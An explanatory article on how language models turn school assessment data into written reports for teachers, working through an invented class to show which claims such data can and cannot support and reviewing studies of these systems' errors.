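# Reliability of reports that language models write from data for teachers and other non-specialists

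## How a language model turns class data into a report

An interpretive report explains what data mean for someone's decisions. Schools have long used such reports, including teachers' comments and the printed notes that come with test results. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers have also produced them with language models, programs that learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of it. The model receives test scores, activity logs or the output of a statistical prediction and returns a few paragraphs for a reader who is not a data analyst, usually a teacher, sometimes a head or a school governor. This is part of learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about learners, such as scores, clicks and time on task.

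The language model often does only one step of the work. Other software stores the marks and calculates the averages, the model writes the text, and a person then acts on it. A report can therefore mislead a teacher even when the model has copied every number correctly.

### Why schools want written interpretations

Teachers had trouble with score reports long before language models. *Applying Score Design Principles in the Design of Score Reports* (Zapata-Rivera, VanWinkle and Zwick, 2012) describes a study in which 147 teachers worked through prototype reports from the American testing organisation ETS and then took a short comprehension test. At least 94% recognised the correct use of each report, but 57% also thought that one pupil's report could be used to judge the mathematics curriculum, which is not a valid use, and 18% thought the same report could decide whether a pupil moves up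 a grade. The teachers also struggled with reliability, percentiles and scaled scores. In a smaller study, 12 teachers generally had difficulty with the standard error of measurement (roughly, how far a pupil's score would vary by chance between sittings) and often skipped long paragraphs.

Alansari, Campbell and Gibbs (2026), in *Teachers as data navigators*, surveyed 971 primary and intermediate teachers in New Zealand. Over 90% were confident that they understood what their data showed about achievement, and 76% said they knew how to compare the outcomes of different groups of pupils. The survey did not test these skills, so it measures only the teachers' confidence.

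Some makers of these reports aim to save teachers time. *Using AI to Close Learning Gaps*, from the online mathematics platform ASSISTments, describes teachers who can see what happened in an assignment but lack the time to work out what to do next. ASSISTments therefore adds a generated summary of 200 to 300 words to its assignment report. According to its help page, *AIDA (AI-Generated Summary Report)*, the summary covers the average score, the concepts students struggled with, "students to note" and recommendations for practice. The summary appears as soon as one student has completed one problem, when any "learning gap" it reports is based on only one answer.

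ASSISTments tried the tool with 246 teachers in late 2025 and counted the assignments they set before and after. Light users went from 3 assignments a month to 7, and heavy users went from 45 to 41. There was no comparison group, and the number of assignments does not show whether the summaries were right. The organisation's internal review found no meaningful decline in accuracy as use grew, but the organisation gives no error rate.

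In *Now Available* (2 June 2026), the Kansas testing programme, KAP, announced AI-generated summaries that compare each district's results with the state's and pick out strengths and "areas for monitoring". KAP suggests using them to communicate with school boards and families, but says users should review them for accuracy first. In Britain, Arbor, whose software holds schools' records, offers narrative summaries of attendance and behaviour for governors and for Ofsted, the English school inspectorate. Arbor describes them on one help page as "perfect for dropping straight into a board report". On another, it acknowledges that its AI features sometimes produce "plausible but incorrect answers", though it also provides a tool that lists the calculated figures behind a response.

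Some research supports the general idea. In *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI to Support Non-experts in Learning Analytics Practice*, Ochoa, Huang and Shao (2025) had people with varying experience of data analysis do three descriptive tasks with ChatGPT. Novices scored nearly as well as experts, and whether participants checked their results helped predict how well they did. The researchers still judged the tools of that time not ready to support non-experts fully. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) found that 12 university educators preferred generated explanations to both a bare dashboard and human teachers' explanations.

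### An invented class

The running example from here on is an invented class of 25 pupils who took two quizzes, each out of 20 marks. The mean score was 12.0 in autumn and 12.8 in spring. The changes in individual pupils' scores had a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 4.0 marks. In spring the 12 boys averaged 12.1 and the 13 girls 13.4, with a standard deviation of 4.5 in each group. Pupil K got 1 of 4 fractions items right. Minutes spent on the school's learning platform correlate with spring scores at r = 0.35, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

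From these data a language model produces an equally invented report:

> Scores rose 8%. Boys are falling behind because they are less engaged. Pupil K has not grasped fractions. More platform time raises scores, so pupils should get more of it.

It is short, clear and easy to act on. Each of its sentences has a fault, which later sections examine.

### The reporting chain

A report starts from the records that the school's software has stored, such as marks, log entries and registers. Sun (2026), in *From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions*, audited the reporting code of ClassQuest, a prototype quiz tool for computing teachers, by feeding it constructed responses. In one case, three pupils had answered every question their teacher gave them, but the report listed all three as missing a question on loops that they had never been given. A teacher who trusted the report would chase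 them for work that was never set. GoGuardian's *AI Summary*, the help page for a similar feature in an assessment product, says that the quality of the summary depends on how complete the report data are.

Sometimes a language model also produces the data that it reports on. In *Automating Data Narratives in Learning Analytics Dashboards using GenAI*, Pinargote, Calderón and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 sort 494 utterances from a recorded group meeting into categories such as coordination and mutual support. They converted the counts to percentages and had GPT-3.5 write feedback from them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-3.5's agreement with human coders ranged from 0.87 for coordination to 0.56 for communication. So feedback on how well someone communicated was based on a percentage that might well have been different if a human had sorted the utterances.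 Of 19 students who saw the resulting dashboard, 6 called its charts and feedback unfair, and 7 called its summary unfair.

The **upstream analysis** is the statistics or predictive model whose results the language model puts into words. Its results can be useless even when the arithmetic is correct. Sun checked 5,456 combinations of correct, wrong, pending and missing answers to one question and found no counting error. But in another constructed case, 4 of 20 pupils answered correctly in the first round, only those 4 took the retry, and all 4 were right again. The report compared 20% with 100% and showed a rise of 80 points, though no pupil had changed. Elsewhere, three correct answers from one pupil in a class of 30 were enough to trigger the advice to move on. Fixed rules, not a language model, produced these reports, and constructed cases cannot show how often such problems occur in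 schools. But a language model that received only "up 80 points" could not detect the problem from its input.

Reports that explain predictions also have a weakness. They explain how a statistical model arrived at a student's predicted grade, but the actual grade may have come about quite differently. *LLMs for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by López-Pernas, Song and colleagues, works through the whole process using synthetic data modelled on a real course. Its statistical model predicts final grades from 11 measures of online activity, and accounts for about 41% of the variation in grades among students whose data was set aside for testing.

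The **prompt** is the text the language model receives: an instruction, usually some context, and the source data, meaning the figures and descriptions the report should draw on. Whoever writes it decides what information the model gets, and can easily ask for conclusions the data don't support. López-Pernas and colleagues sent the language model a list of activity measures with an importance score for each. The score shows how much worse the predictions get when that measure's values are shuffled among students. It doesn't show direction, so a high score for forum posts could mean that posts raise the predicted grade or lower it. They still asked for a narrative on how the measures "influence students' predicted grades", and the language model described every measure as beneficial. The chapter notes that the importance scores could not establish this.

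They then gave the model the predicted grade at seven levels of forum posting instead, from very low to very high. This time its sentence correctly described a rise followed by a slight dip. The model was Gemma 2B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer and far weaker than current models. A stronger model might have pointed out that the earlier scores lacked a direction, but it could not have worked out the direction from them.

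When a language model writes the text of a report, it gives the figures emphasis, order and tone. Lorié and Dadey (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* that in a conventional state test report on a pupil, the only text that may vary is the pupil's name and the description of the achievement level. Staff can therefore check every version before any family sees one. They lose that safeguard if a model writes new text for each pupil, and somebody must then show that the system rarely if ever draws an inference the test's designers would reject. Lorié and Dadey doubt that today's state programmes can do this, and expect them to stay with a set of interpretations that experts validate before testing begins. They also cite a rule in the American professional standards for testing, written before these models existed, that whoever issues automatically generated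 interpretations should make their sources, rationale and empirical basis available and describe their limitations.

Some designers separate the analysis from the writing. *StoryLensEdu* (2026), a research system, uses one software agent to find trends and anomalies in a student's records and another to turn them into a story based on the Hero's Journey. This separation makes errors easier to locate. The story pattern is riskier because it calls for an ordeal and a triumph, and many students have terms that include neither.

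A teacher can make a bad decision from a sound report, for example by judging the curriculum from one pupil's results. If the report is unsound, the decision depends largely on whether the teacher notices. Lorié and Dadey consider a system that goes straight from pupils' answers to teaching recommendations, with no assessment model in between. They argue that teachers' expertise would not be enough to evaluate the advice, because teachers would not know how the system had processed the answers. They propose basing recommendations on a well-founded assessment model, letting teachers ask what a recommendation is based on, and keeping other courses of action open. Kansas asks users to review summaries for accuracy, which is reasonable for a proficiency rate that a district officer can look up in a table, but much harder to do for an explanation of why the rate fell.

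### Five kinds of claim

A claim is one statement in a report that a reader can judge separately against the data. Some claims need more evidence than others, but the grammar of a sentence does little to show how much is needed.

| Kind of claim | Example for the invented class | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | The spring mean was 12.8. | Complete records and correct arithmetic |
| Comparison | Girls averaged 1.3 marks more than boys in spring. | The same, plus groups and tests that are alike enough to compare; for any wider conclusion, a gap that chance would not readily produce |
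| Explanation | The class improved because of the new seating plan. | Evidence that this cause was at work and that rival causes do not account for the result |
| Prediction | Pupil K will fail the summer exam. | A record of how often such forecasts came true for other pupils |
| Recommendation | Give Pupil K the extra workbook. | Evidence that the action helps pupils in this position, and helps more than the alternatives |

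The order is only rough. A prediction can be good without an explanation, as when forum posts predict grades well but don't affect them. But recommendations nearly always assume an unstated explanation. Recommending the workbook makes sense only if Pupil K is struggling because of a lack of practice.

Zapata-Rivera and colleagues drew up a similar scheme for ETS. The statement "There were 6 grammatical errors in this essay" describes only the essay, and agreement with a human judge's count is enough to support it. "John may need to work on grammar" is about the student, so they wanted to know whether a parallel test would suggest the same thing, whether different raters would reach the same conclusion from the same answers, and how the statement related to more focused diagnostic measures or to teachers' judgements. Even with that evidence, they kept the "may" and left the teacher to confirm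 the statement. A language model can generate either sentence just as easily, and can drop the "may" without any change in the data.

One sentence often makes several claims. "Boys are falling behind because they are less engaged" compares scores, compares engagement and attributes the difference in scores to the difference in engagement. Counted this way, the four sentences of the invented report make seven claims, and a reader who marks each sentence right or wrong as a whole will miss some of them.

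### Faithfulness and truth

A contradicted claim is one that the source data show to be false, such as "Boys outscored girls in spring" for the invented class. An unsupported claim is one that the source data neither establish nor refute, such as "The spring quiz was harder" when the data include nothing about difficulty. An unsupported claim may still be true. In the chapter by López-Pernas and colleagues, the importance scores did not support the sentence about the benefit of forum posts, but the later analysis showed that more posting generally went with a higher predicted grade. A teacher reading the first version could not tell whether that sentence was a finding or a guess.

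A misleading claim has correct figures, but its wording or omissions suggest a false conclusion. For example, "Pupils gained 0.8 marks between autumn and spring" is correct as an average, but many readers will think nearly everyone improved. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.0 marks, nine or ten of the 25 pupils would have scored lower in spring.

All three definitions use the source data as the standard, and so does faithfulness, which is agreement between a text and its source data. A faithful report may still be untrue. Suppose the spring file had recorded an absent pupil as scoring zero. A report that gave the mean as 12.8 would be faithful, but the 24 pupils who sat the quiz would have averaged 13.3. The text and the file would agree, so someone could find the error only by checking the file against what happened in the classroom. Similarly, "the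 class's accuracy rose by 80 points on the retry" would be faithful to the figures in Sun's constructed case, even though nobody had improved.

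## Deciding what the data can support

Before a language model writes a report, someone has to decide which conclusions the data can support. For a single class, a spreadsheet is enough, and the result is a short list of statements with the supporting figures for each. This step is easy to skip because the model will produce a fluent report without it.

### What 25 pupils can show

The invented class's mean score rose from 12.0 to 12.8. A report can state this as a fact about these pupils and these two quizzes without statistical inference, but it needs inference to treat the rise as a sign of something more lasting, such as better teaching, which should appear again with similar pupils.

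The standard error measures how much an average typically varies by chance between similar groups of pupils. For the average gain, it is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by the square root of the number of pupils, or 4.0 / √25 = 0.8 marks. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result (2.06 for a group of 25). The average gain here is also 0.8 marks, so the interval is 0.8 ± 1.65, or about −0.9 to 2.5. Loosely, these are the true average gains that fit the data reasonably well. More exactly, intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95 times in 100.

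The interval includes both zero and a gain of 2 marks, a tenth of the quiz total, so a report can't claim either that pupils like these improve or that they don't. With the same spread of changes, it would take about 100 pupils for a rise of 0.8 marks to give an interval that excludes zero. The calculation also assumes that the two quizzes were equally hard.

The gap between girls and boys is even less certain, because each average rests on about a dozen pupils. Its standard error is 4.5 × √(1/12 + 1/13) = 1.8 marks, and the interval is 1.3 ± 3.7, or about −2.4 to 5.0, so boys could be ahead in the wider population that these pupils resemble. Even if the gap is real, it is a poor guide to who needs help, because scores are so spread out that a boy picked at random would outscore a girl picked at random about 42% of the time. "Falling behind" also describes a trend, and nobody recorded separate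 averages for boys and girls in autumn, so the data cannot show one.

Calculating an interval for the correlation of 0.35 between platform time and spring scores takes one more step. A correlation cannot go above 1, which makes its chance variation lopsided, so statisticians first convert it to a scale without that limit: z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), here 0.365. The standard error on that scale is 1/√(n − 3) = 0.213. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval of about −0.05 to 0.65, from no relation to a fairly strong one. No interval can show whether extra minutes would *raise* scores.

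All three intervals assume that someone chose the comparison before looking at the results. A language model told to pick out notable patterns chooses it afterwards. If the model has 20 independent comparisons to choose from in a class with no real differences, each has a 5% chance of an interval that excludes zero, and the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. It is safer to choose the comparisons in advance and have the model write about all of them, including those that show nothing notable.

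### One pupil, four questions

Results for individual pupils are less reliable than class averages. Suppose each quiz has 20 one-mark items and a pupil has a 60% chance of getting each one right, in both autumn and spring. The pupil's score will vary around 12 with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 2.2 marks, and the difference between the two scores will have a standard deviation of 3.1 marks. In a class of 25 such pupils, about three would drop by four marks or more with no change in what they know, and a report that flags every drop of that size would flag them.

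Pupil K got 1 of 4 fractions items right. If K had an even chance of getting each item right, the four answers could come out in 16 equally likely ways. One has no right answers and four have exactly one, so K would get 1 or fewer right 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time. In a class where everybody had an even chance, about eight pupils would do this badly. With the same even chance on 20 items, the probability of getting 5 or fewer right, which is also 25% or less, would be only 2%. A 95% interval for K's underlying success rate, based on the four items, runs from about 1% to 81%, so the claim that K "has not grasped fractions" goes far beyond the evidence. Raw counts at least let a reader see the problem, because they show how many items each result rests on, as *How Are Subscores Reported?* points out, whereas "25%" hides it.

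A score on one part of a test, like K's on fractions, is a subscore. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, tested how misleading short subscores can be. They divided a real examination for future primary teachers, with 30 mathematics and 30 science items, into three forms of matching difficulty, each with ten items per subject. On the first form, 6,035 people scored 4 or lower in science, a bottom band that would normally mark them out for extra teaching. Of these people, 34% were above that band on the second form and 49% were above it on the third.

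Profiles of strengths and weaknesses were even less consistent across forms. Among 373 people who scored 7 in science and 5 in mathematics on the first form, only about half scored higher in science than in mathematics on either of the other two forms.

Reliability is the correlation between scores on a test and scores on a parallel version of it. For these ten-item subscores, it was between 0.46 and 0.60. Under the standard formula for shortening a test, cutting ten items to four would lower a reliability of 0.5 to about 0.29. Sinharay and colleagues estimate a person's true subscore as the group average plus the reliability times the person's distance from that average. If the invented class averaged 2.5 out of 4 on fractions, the estimate for K would be 2.5 + 0.29 × (1 − 2.5), or about 2.1. This puts K about 0.4 points below the average instead of 1.5, because four answers carry so little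 information.

By one criterion, a subscore is worth reporting only if it estimates a person's true level in that topic better than the total score does. A survey of 25 operational tests found that 16 had no subscore that met this criterion, though several of those 16 reported subscores anyway. In simulations, a subscore needed roughly 20 items to meet it, and the topics had to be distinct enough that their true scores correlated below about 0.85. Few classroom quizzes have 20 items on a single topic such as fractions, but a teacher can merge narrow topics into a broader one or set more questions.

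Averaging subscores over a class helps less than people expect. Sinharay and colleagues call it a common misconception that errors in subscores based on few questions simply cancel out in a group average, and they point to cases where average subscores added no information beyond the average total score.

### Missing pupils and misleading names

Gaps in the records alone can produce a trend. Suppose four of the 25 pupils had missed the spring quiz, and those four had averaged 8.0 in autumn. The other 21 would have averaged 12.8 in autumn. If they averaged 12.8 again in spring, the class mean would show the same rise from 12.0 to 12.8, even though the pupils who sat both quizzes had not improved on average. To avoid this, the report should compare only pupils with both scores and state how many there are.

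The name of a measure can also suggest more than the data shows. School software may store minutes on a platform under a heading such as "engagement", and the language model will report them as engagement. But a pupil can leave the page open during lunch, and a quick pupil needs fewer minutes for the same work. Whoever prepares the list should rename the column "minutes logged in" before any report uses it.

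For the invented class, the finished list could look like this:

| Topic | What a report may say | What it would take to say more |
|---|---|---|
| Change since autumn | The average was 0.8 marks higher in spring. With 25 pupils, a rise of that size could be chance. | Quizzes of known, equal difficulty, and more pupils or more quizzes |
| Girls and boys | In spring girls averaged 13.4 and boys 12.1. The groups overlapped heavily and the gap could be chance. | Autumn averages for each group, and the same gap on further quizzes |
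| Pupil K | K got 1 of 4 fractions items right. A few more questions would help to show whether K needs support. | Many more fractions items, or the teacher's knowledge of K's other work |
| Platform time | Pupils who logged more minutes tended to score somewhat higher. With so few pupils, this may not hold elsewhere. | A larger group, and for any advice to spend more time, evidence about cause |

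A predicted grade would need its own entry because it is subject to the errors of the model that predicted it. How to word such doubts so that teachers understand them comes later.

### Reading groups from eye movements

A published system shows what can happen without such a list. For *LLMs as Educational Analysts* (2025), Davalos, Zhang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of fifth-graders at a school in the south-eastern United States as they read on laptops and answered multiple-choice questions. In the assessment the team describes most fully, 46 pupils read a three-page passage on women's suffrage. The team computed ten measures from the recordings, including reading speed, the share of lines a pupil looked at and the rate of backward eye movements.

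They then sorted the pupils with k-means, a common method of clustering, which means finding groups in data without being told what the groups are. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The user picks the number of groups, and the algorithm takes that many cases at random as starting centres. It assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats both steps until no case changes group. If the user picks four groups, the algorithm will return four even when the class has no real groups.

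GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the teacher's report from the group profiles, score distributions, results by question and official reading standards. It listed pupils by ID number under four labels: 12 "Steady Comprehenders", 17 "Engaged but Inconsistent", 8 "Advanced Readers" and 6 "Emerging Comprehenders". It also gave advice for each group, such as individual reading practice for the "Emerging Comprehenders". The lists add up to 43 pupils, and the other three are missing without explanation.

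#### How separate were the groups?

The silhouette score measures how well a set of groups fits the data. For each pupil, let *a* be the average distance to the others in the same group and *b* the average distance to the members of the nearest other group, where distance means difference on the measures used. The pupil's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. It is near 1 when the pupil is much closer to their own group than to any other, 0 when the pupil is equally close to their own group and the nearest other one, and negative when the pupil is closer to another group. The score for the whole grouping is the average over pupils.

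Davalos and colleagues report a silhouette score of 0.16. A pupil with that score is on average 84% as far from members of their own group as from members of the next group, so they hardly belong to a separate type of reader. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, give the usual thresholds as 0.5 for evidence of clustering and 0.7 for strong evidence. *Where are the vulnerable children?*, a study of child development in Queensland, treats any score under 0.2 as problematic.

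A low score does not prove that there are no groups. Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated data with real subgroups and 15 measures per case, and in their main example none of the raw data sets reached 0.5. So the 46 pupils might fall into types that ten noisy measures blur together. But reporting groups requires evidence that they exist, and a score of 0.16 is very weak evidence. The groups were also small, with between 6 and 17 pupils in each of the four, whereas Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 cases per expected group even when the groups are well separated. They also warn that k-means overstates the certainty with which it assigns cases that lie between two centres. Many pupils probably lie between centres here, because the groups are so close together, yet each appears under a single label with no sign of doubt.

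The result also depended on the clustering method. Two other methods divided the same pupils into six and eight groups, with scores of 0.16 and 0.13. The team preferred k-means partly because it gave fewer groups, since longer prompts had led the language model to make things up. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it isn't evidence of how many kinds of reader there were among the pupils.

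Davalos and colleagues don't report checking whether their groups were stable, which would have taken little extra work. *Exploratory cluster analysis of self-reported adverse events associated with antidepressants* has a similarly low score, 0.219, and the researchers acknowledged that the groups weren't separated well enough. They therefore resampled their 500 patients 1,000 times to see whether the same two groups came back. The groups largely did, with an average agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Stability doesn't show that groups are distinct, but unstable groups would be a reason to drop the labels altogether.

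#### Why the significance tests do not help

To support the grouping, the team reports that 8 of the 10 eye-movement measures differed significantly between the groups. The test was a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them. But k-means had formed the groups by making the variation inside them as small as it could on those same ten measures, so a significant result was close to guaranteed.

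The 25 pupils in the invented class could be ranked by spring score and split in the middle into "Strong Achievers" and "Emerging Achievers". Even if the scores follow a single bell curve, with no distinct types of pupil, the upper half will average about 7 marks more than the lower. An ordinary test of that difference gives a t value of about 6.6, where anything above roughly 2 counts as significant, but the result is significant only because the pupils were split by score.

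In simulations by Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, the ordinary test found a difference between clusters with the same true mean in 85% to 100% of runs. A sound test at the usual level would do so in 5%. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) found in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that forming the groups on one set of pupils and testing them on another does not solve the problem. Chen and Witten explain that the new pupils still have to be assigned to groups, which is done using the same measures that are being tested.

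Both later papers offer corrected tests, which measure how unusual a difference is among data sets that would have produced the same groups. A school report can take the simpler approach of comparing the groups on something that wasn't used to form them. The obvious choice here was the comprehension test the pupils had just taken. Davalos and colleagues publish no comprehension scores by group, so a reader cannot tell whether the "Advanced Readers" understood the passage better than the "Emerging Comprehenders" did. The table of significance tests is still useful as a description, because it shows that the groups differed most in the share of lines they looked at.

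#### From gaze to comprehension

Three of the four labels describe how well pupils read or understand, but the algorithm used only data on how their eyes moved. Mézière, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Eye Movements From a “Read-Only” Task to Predict Text Comprehension*, found that eye movements helped to predict how well 62 adults recalled passages of fiction. But in the earlier research they review, the best predictors changed from one comprehension test to the next, and no single measure predicted comprehension on all of them. One study linked frequent backward movements, one of the measures used to form the four groups, to better comprehension, and a later study found no significant link. The pupils in the four groups were also about ten years old, while the 2025 study tested adults.

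Some of the wording has no visible basis in the data. The report describes the "Advanced Readers" as having robust abilities, "particularly in narrative understanding". The pupils had read only one passage, about the history of women's suffrage, so the data could not show whether they understood narrative better than other kinds of text. A newer language model might well avoid that phrase, but it could not make the groups any more distinct.

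#### What the evaluation covered

Few teachers can interpret a table of eye-movement measures, and having researchers interpret every cluster by hand would not scale to many classrooms. Davalos and colleagues address this with short labels that make the profiles usable for teachers. They argue that the labels help teachers spot patterns quickly and plan support.

The five teachers surveyed rated the cluster section 4.20 out of 5 for helpfulness, the highest of six sections, and four of them called it the most useful. One praised its "succinct overview with identified students". The recommendations scored only 3.20, and teachers found them generic.

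These ratings are decent evidence that the section was appealing and easy to read, though they come from very few people. They are not evidence that pupils were given the right labels, because a teacher could fill in the survey, rating each section's helpfulness and adding comments, without checking any label against a pupil's work.

A model judge, a language model that grades another model's text, also rated the reports five times for each of three assessments and gave about 4 out of 5 on average. Its criteria included clarity, relevance, coherence, depth of insight, fairness and use of evidence. The abstract says accuracy was evaluated, but it is not among the listed criteria, and "use of evidence" is a single rating for a whole report. The paper describes no check of individual claims against the data, by a person or by a model, so the number of true claims is unknown. The judge's scores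 rose as the team revised the prompt in response to teachers' comments, which suggests that the presentation improved.

The teachers' most useful advice was about the section on outliers, where the report singled out pupil 164 for "intensive, personalized support" based on one reading session. They recommended emphasizing follow-up assessment over drastic intervention. The same advice applies to the group labels, because a teacher would learn more from listening to a pupil read for a few minutes than from the label. Another of their suggestions could make the report worse. They wanted to replace "good comprehension" with something more precise, such as "grade-level comprehension", but that claim requires a comparison with national or state norms.

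Davalos and colleagues call human oversight crucial. Their follow-up, *Designing Gaze Analytics for ELA Instruction* (2025), adds that teachers must be able to verify a model's explanations and trace them back to observable behaviour. This is hard with the original labels, because "Emerging Comprehender" is defined only by membership of the group.

*ClickSight* (Radmehr, Tran and colleagues, 2026) interprets logs of students' clicks in two simulations, a virtual pharmacy and a chemistry laboratory. Researchers define the learning strategies and the possible levels of each before the language model receives any data. For each strategy, the model first selects the relevant actions from the log, then explains what each one indicates, and then assigns a level with a justification. The final text draws on those judgements.

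Because the levels have definitions, someone can show when an assigned level is wrong. The evaluation covered 365 students and used a model judge, which the team had calibrated against human experts, to compare the interpretations with known correct levels. The results were good for most of the 12 language models tried, though a strategy that experts defined badly would still produce bad labels. For strategies that depend on exact quantities, interpretations improved when software extracted precise summaries of the student's actions for the model.

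## Preparing the data and limiting what the model may write

Once the list of statements the data can support is ready, the designer of a reporting system decides what to send the language model and how much of the wording to leave to it. The input could be a picture of a chart, a table of raw marks, or finished results with notes on what they mean. Both choices affect how many errors can get into a report and how much work it takes to find them.

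### Charts, marks and course information

Three linked studies at the University of the Basque Country show what changes as a model gets better input. The team had a dashboard of charts showing students' marks and wanted to add a written explanation beside each chart because teachers often find such charts hard to interpret.

In the first study, *A Preliminary Study on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Villamañe, Renobales-Irusta and Álvarez worked with two teachers and refined their GPT-4o prompts over four rounds. At first they gave the model only an image of the chart. GPT-4o misread radar charts, which plot each mark along its own spoke, and in one example read a mark of 80 as 20. It also got the last values wrong in bar charts with many bars. The paper gives ten bars as an example, while *Enhancing Dashboards with Data Storytelling using Generative AI* (Renobales-Irusta,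 Villamañe and Alvarez, 2025), an overview of all three studies, reports the problem for charts with more than 20 items.

In the second round the team typed the marks into the prompt alongside the chart, and these errors disappeared. They also tried sending only the marks, but judged the text richer when the chart was included. A newer model would probably misread fewer charts, but there is still little reason to rely on an image alone, because the software that draws the chart already has the numbers.

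Some of GPT-4o's sentences were wrong even though the figures were correct. In the final round, one prompt gave the group's first-exam results as a mean of 39.5% and a median of 51.5%. GPT-4o wrote that most students had scored around 39.5%. But a median of 51.5% means that at least half of them scored 51.5% or more, so some very low marks had probably pulled the mean down. It also wrote that one student, with 53%, had beaten most of the group because he was above the mean. He had, narrowly, but being above the mean did not prove it, since a student with 45% would also have been above the mean but in the lower half. The two teachers were satisfied with this round's results.

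The early texts were too long, so the team gave each chart three buttons: one for an explanation of the chart type, one for an interpretation of the marks, and one for conclusions and recommendations. In the second study, 15 teachers saw charts of real students' marks with all three kinds of text and filled in a questionnaire. They found the texts valuable and had a very positive attitude to the system. But all of them had technical backgrounds, and their opinions are not evidence that they understood the charts correctly.

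This study also exposed a new problem. The model commented on students' knowledge of "this topic" without being told the topics, which it had inferred from the names of the tests. The outputs published with the first study show how much a name can matter. When the prompt called two tests "Partial Exam 1" and "Partial Exam 2", GPT-4o described a student's marks of 53% and 75% as "significant progress". When the prompt called them a use case test and a domain model test, which are different topics in software design, it described fairly solid knowledge of one and deep understanding of the other. The names may not account for the whole difference, because the two prompts also asked for different things. But if the tests covered different topics, the "progress" may only mean that the student found the second topic easier.

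For the third study, in *Data Storytelling in Learning Analytics*, Álvarez, Renobales-Irusta and Villamañe gave the model the course design. Two teachers of a course on information systems listed eight competences, such as creating data models, and the team linked them to the 12 exams and practical exercises. From the 60 enrolled students, the team drew a sample of 15 that reflected how many had complete, partial or no results. The teachers then rated their agreement with the text about each student on a scale from 1 to 5.

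In a poor first attempt, the model reported that one student was weak at data modelling, with 3.2 in an exam, but "paradoxically" had 7.2 in the matching practical work. The teachers could explain the difference, because students sat the exam alone but did the practical work in groups. The team then labelled each assessment "individual" or "group", and the model pointed out that contrast in its new text and recommended more individual practice. It also suggested exam pressure as a possible reason, but the marks could not show whether this was true.

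With the labels in place, agreement averaged 4.38 for the 12 students with complete results, but only 2.25 for the two who had missed some assessments. In these cases the model highlighted a low score in one exam and left out that the student had not taken the other two exams. About nine of the 60 students had gaps in their results.

The prompt may have contributed to the omission. It set a 250-word limit and included instructions not to describe the data and to focus only on what was especially relevant. Álvarez and colleagues propose adding instructions for incomplete data. Giving every missed exam an explicit entry, such as "Exam 2: not taken", would also help.

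The course design clearly made the text more specific, because the model could name a competence where it had previously written "this topic". It is uncertain how much the course design improved the reports overall, because nobody rated texts about the same students without it, and the ratings measure the agreement of two teachers who had written the list of competences themselves.

### Calculating before writing

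Only the teachers could supply the "individual" and "group" labels. But averages, gaps, intervals and counts of missing pupils follow from the records, so a program should calculate them and pass the results to the language model. The program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, and people can test it on constructed cases, as Sun did with ClassQuest. If the model works out the figures as it writes, it can make a different mistake in each report.

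In the Basque example, GPT-4o correctly converted 68% into 1.7 marks out of 2.5. Estimating what a pupil knows from a long record of answers is much harder, and a bigger worry than small sums. Researchers call this task learner modelling, and a language model does it informally whenever it writes that a pupil "has not grasped fractions".

*Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a language model and a small specialised program predicted whether a student's next answer would be right. Each system received the student's answers so far and the skill that each question tested. The data were about 450,000 answers from nearly 8,000 students on ASSISTments in 2009–10. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing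 gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The specialised program, a neural network trained only on sequences of answers, scored 0.83 on students whose answers were not in its training data. The language model, Llama 3 8B, scored 0.69 without extra training and 0.77 after nearly 198 hours of training on the same kind of data. Both before and after the extra training, it sometimes lowered its estimate of a student's mastery after a right answer or raised it after a wrong one. A teacher could therefore read in a report based on such estimates that a student was getting worse just after the student had done well.

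The comparison put the language model at a disadvantage. Llama 3 8B is small and now old, and the researchers allowed it to answer only "0" or "1", without writing out its working or using tools. A current model can write a program, run it on the pupils' records and use the results, and could probably train a specialised network of this kind if asked. The AUC figures are therefore little evidence of what current models can do with code. They do suggest that the estimate should come from a program made for the purpose, even if a language model writes it.

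Having a model write the analysis code saves programming effort, but somebody still has to check the analysis. If the model writes new code for each report, the handling of the data can change each time, such as whether an absent pupil counts as zero or whether the code compares only pupils with both scores. Two classes with identical marks could then get different averages without an error message. To avoid this, a developer can have the model write the code once, test it on cases with known answers, and run the same version for every class.

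For the invented class, the program might hand over this:

> Spring quiz: 25 of 25 pupils sat it. Mean 12.8 out of 20.
> Change in mean since autumn: 0.8 marks higher. 95% interval: −0.9 to 2.5. Could be chance: yes.
> Relative difficulty of the two quizzes: unknown.
> Pupil K, fractions: 1 of 4 items right. Enough items to judge: no.
> Minutes logged in and spring score: r = 0.35. Evidence about cause: none.

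The sheet supplies the word "higher" and a judgement of whether the difference could be due to chance, so the model does not have to work out either from the numbers. It also lists what nobody knows. However, the model cannot detect anything the program did not check for, such as three friends whose marks all fell sharply after they stopped sitting together.

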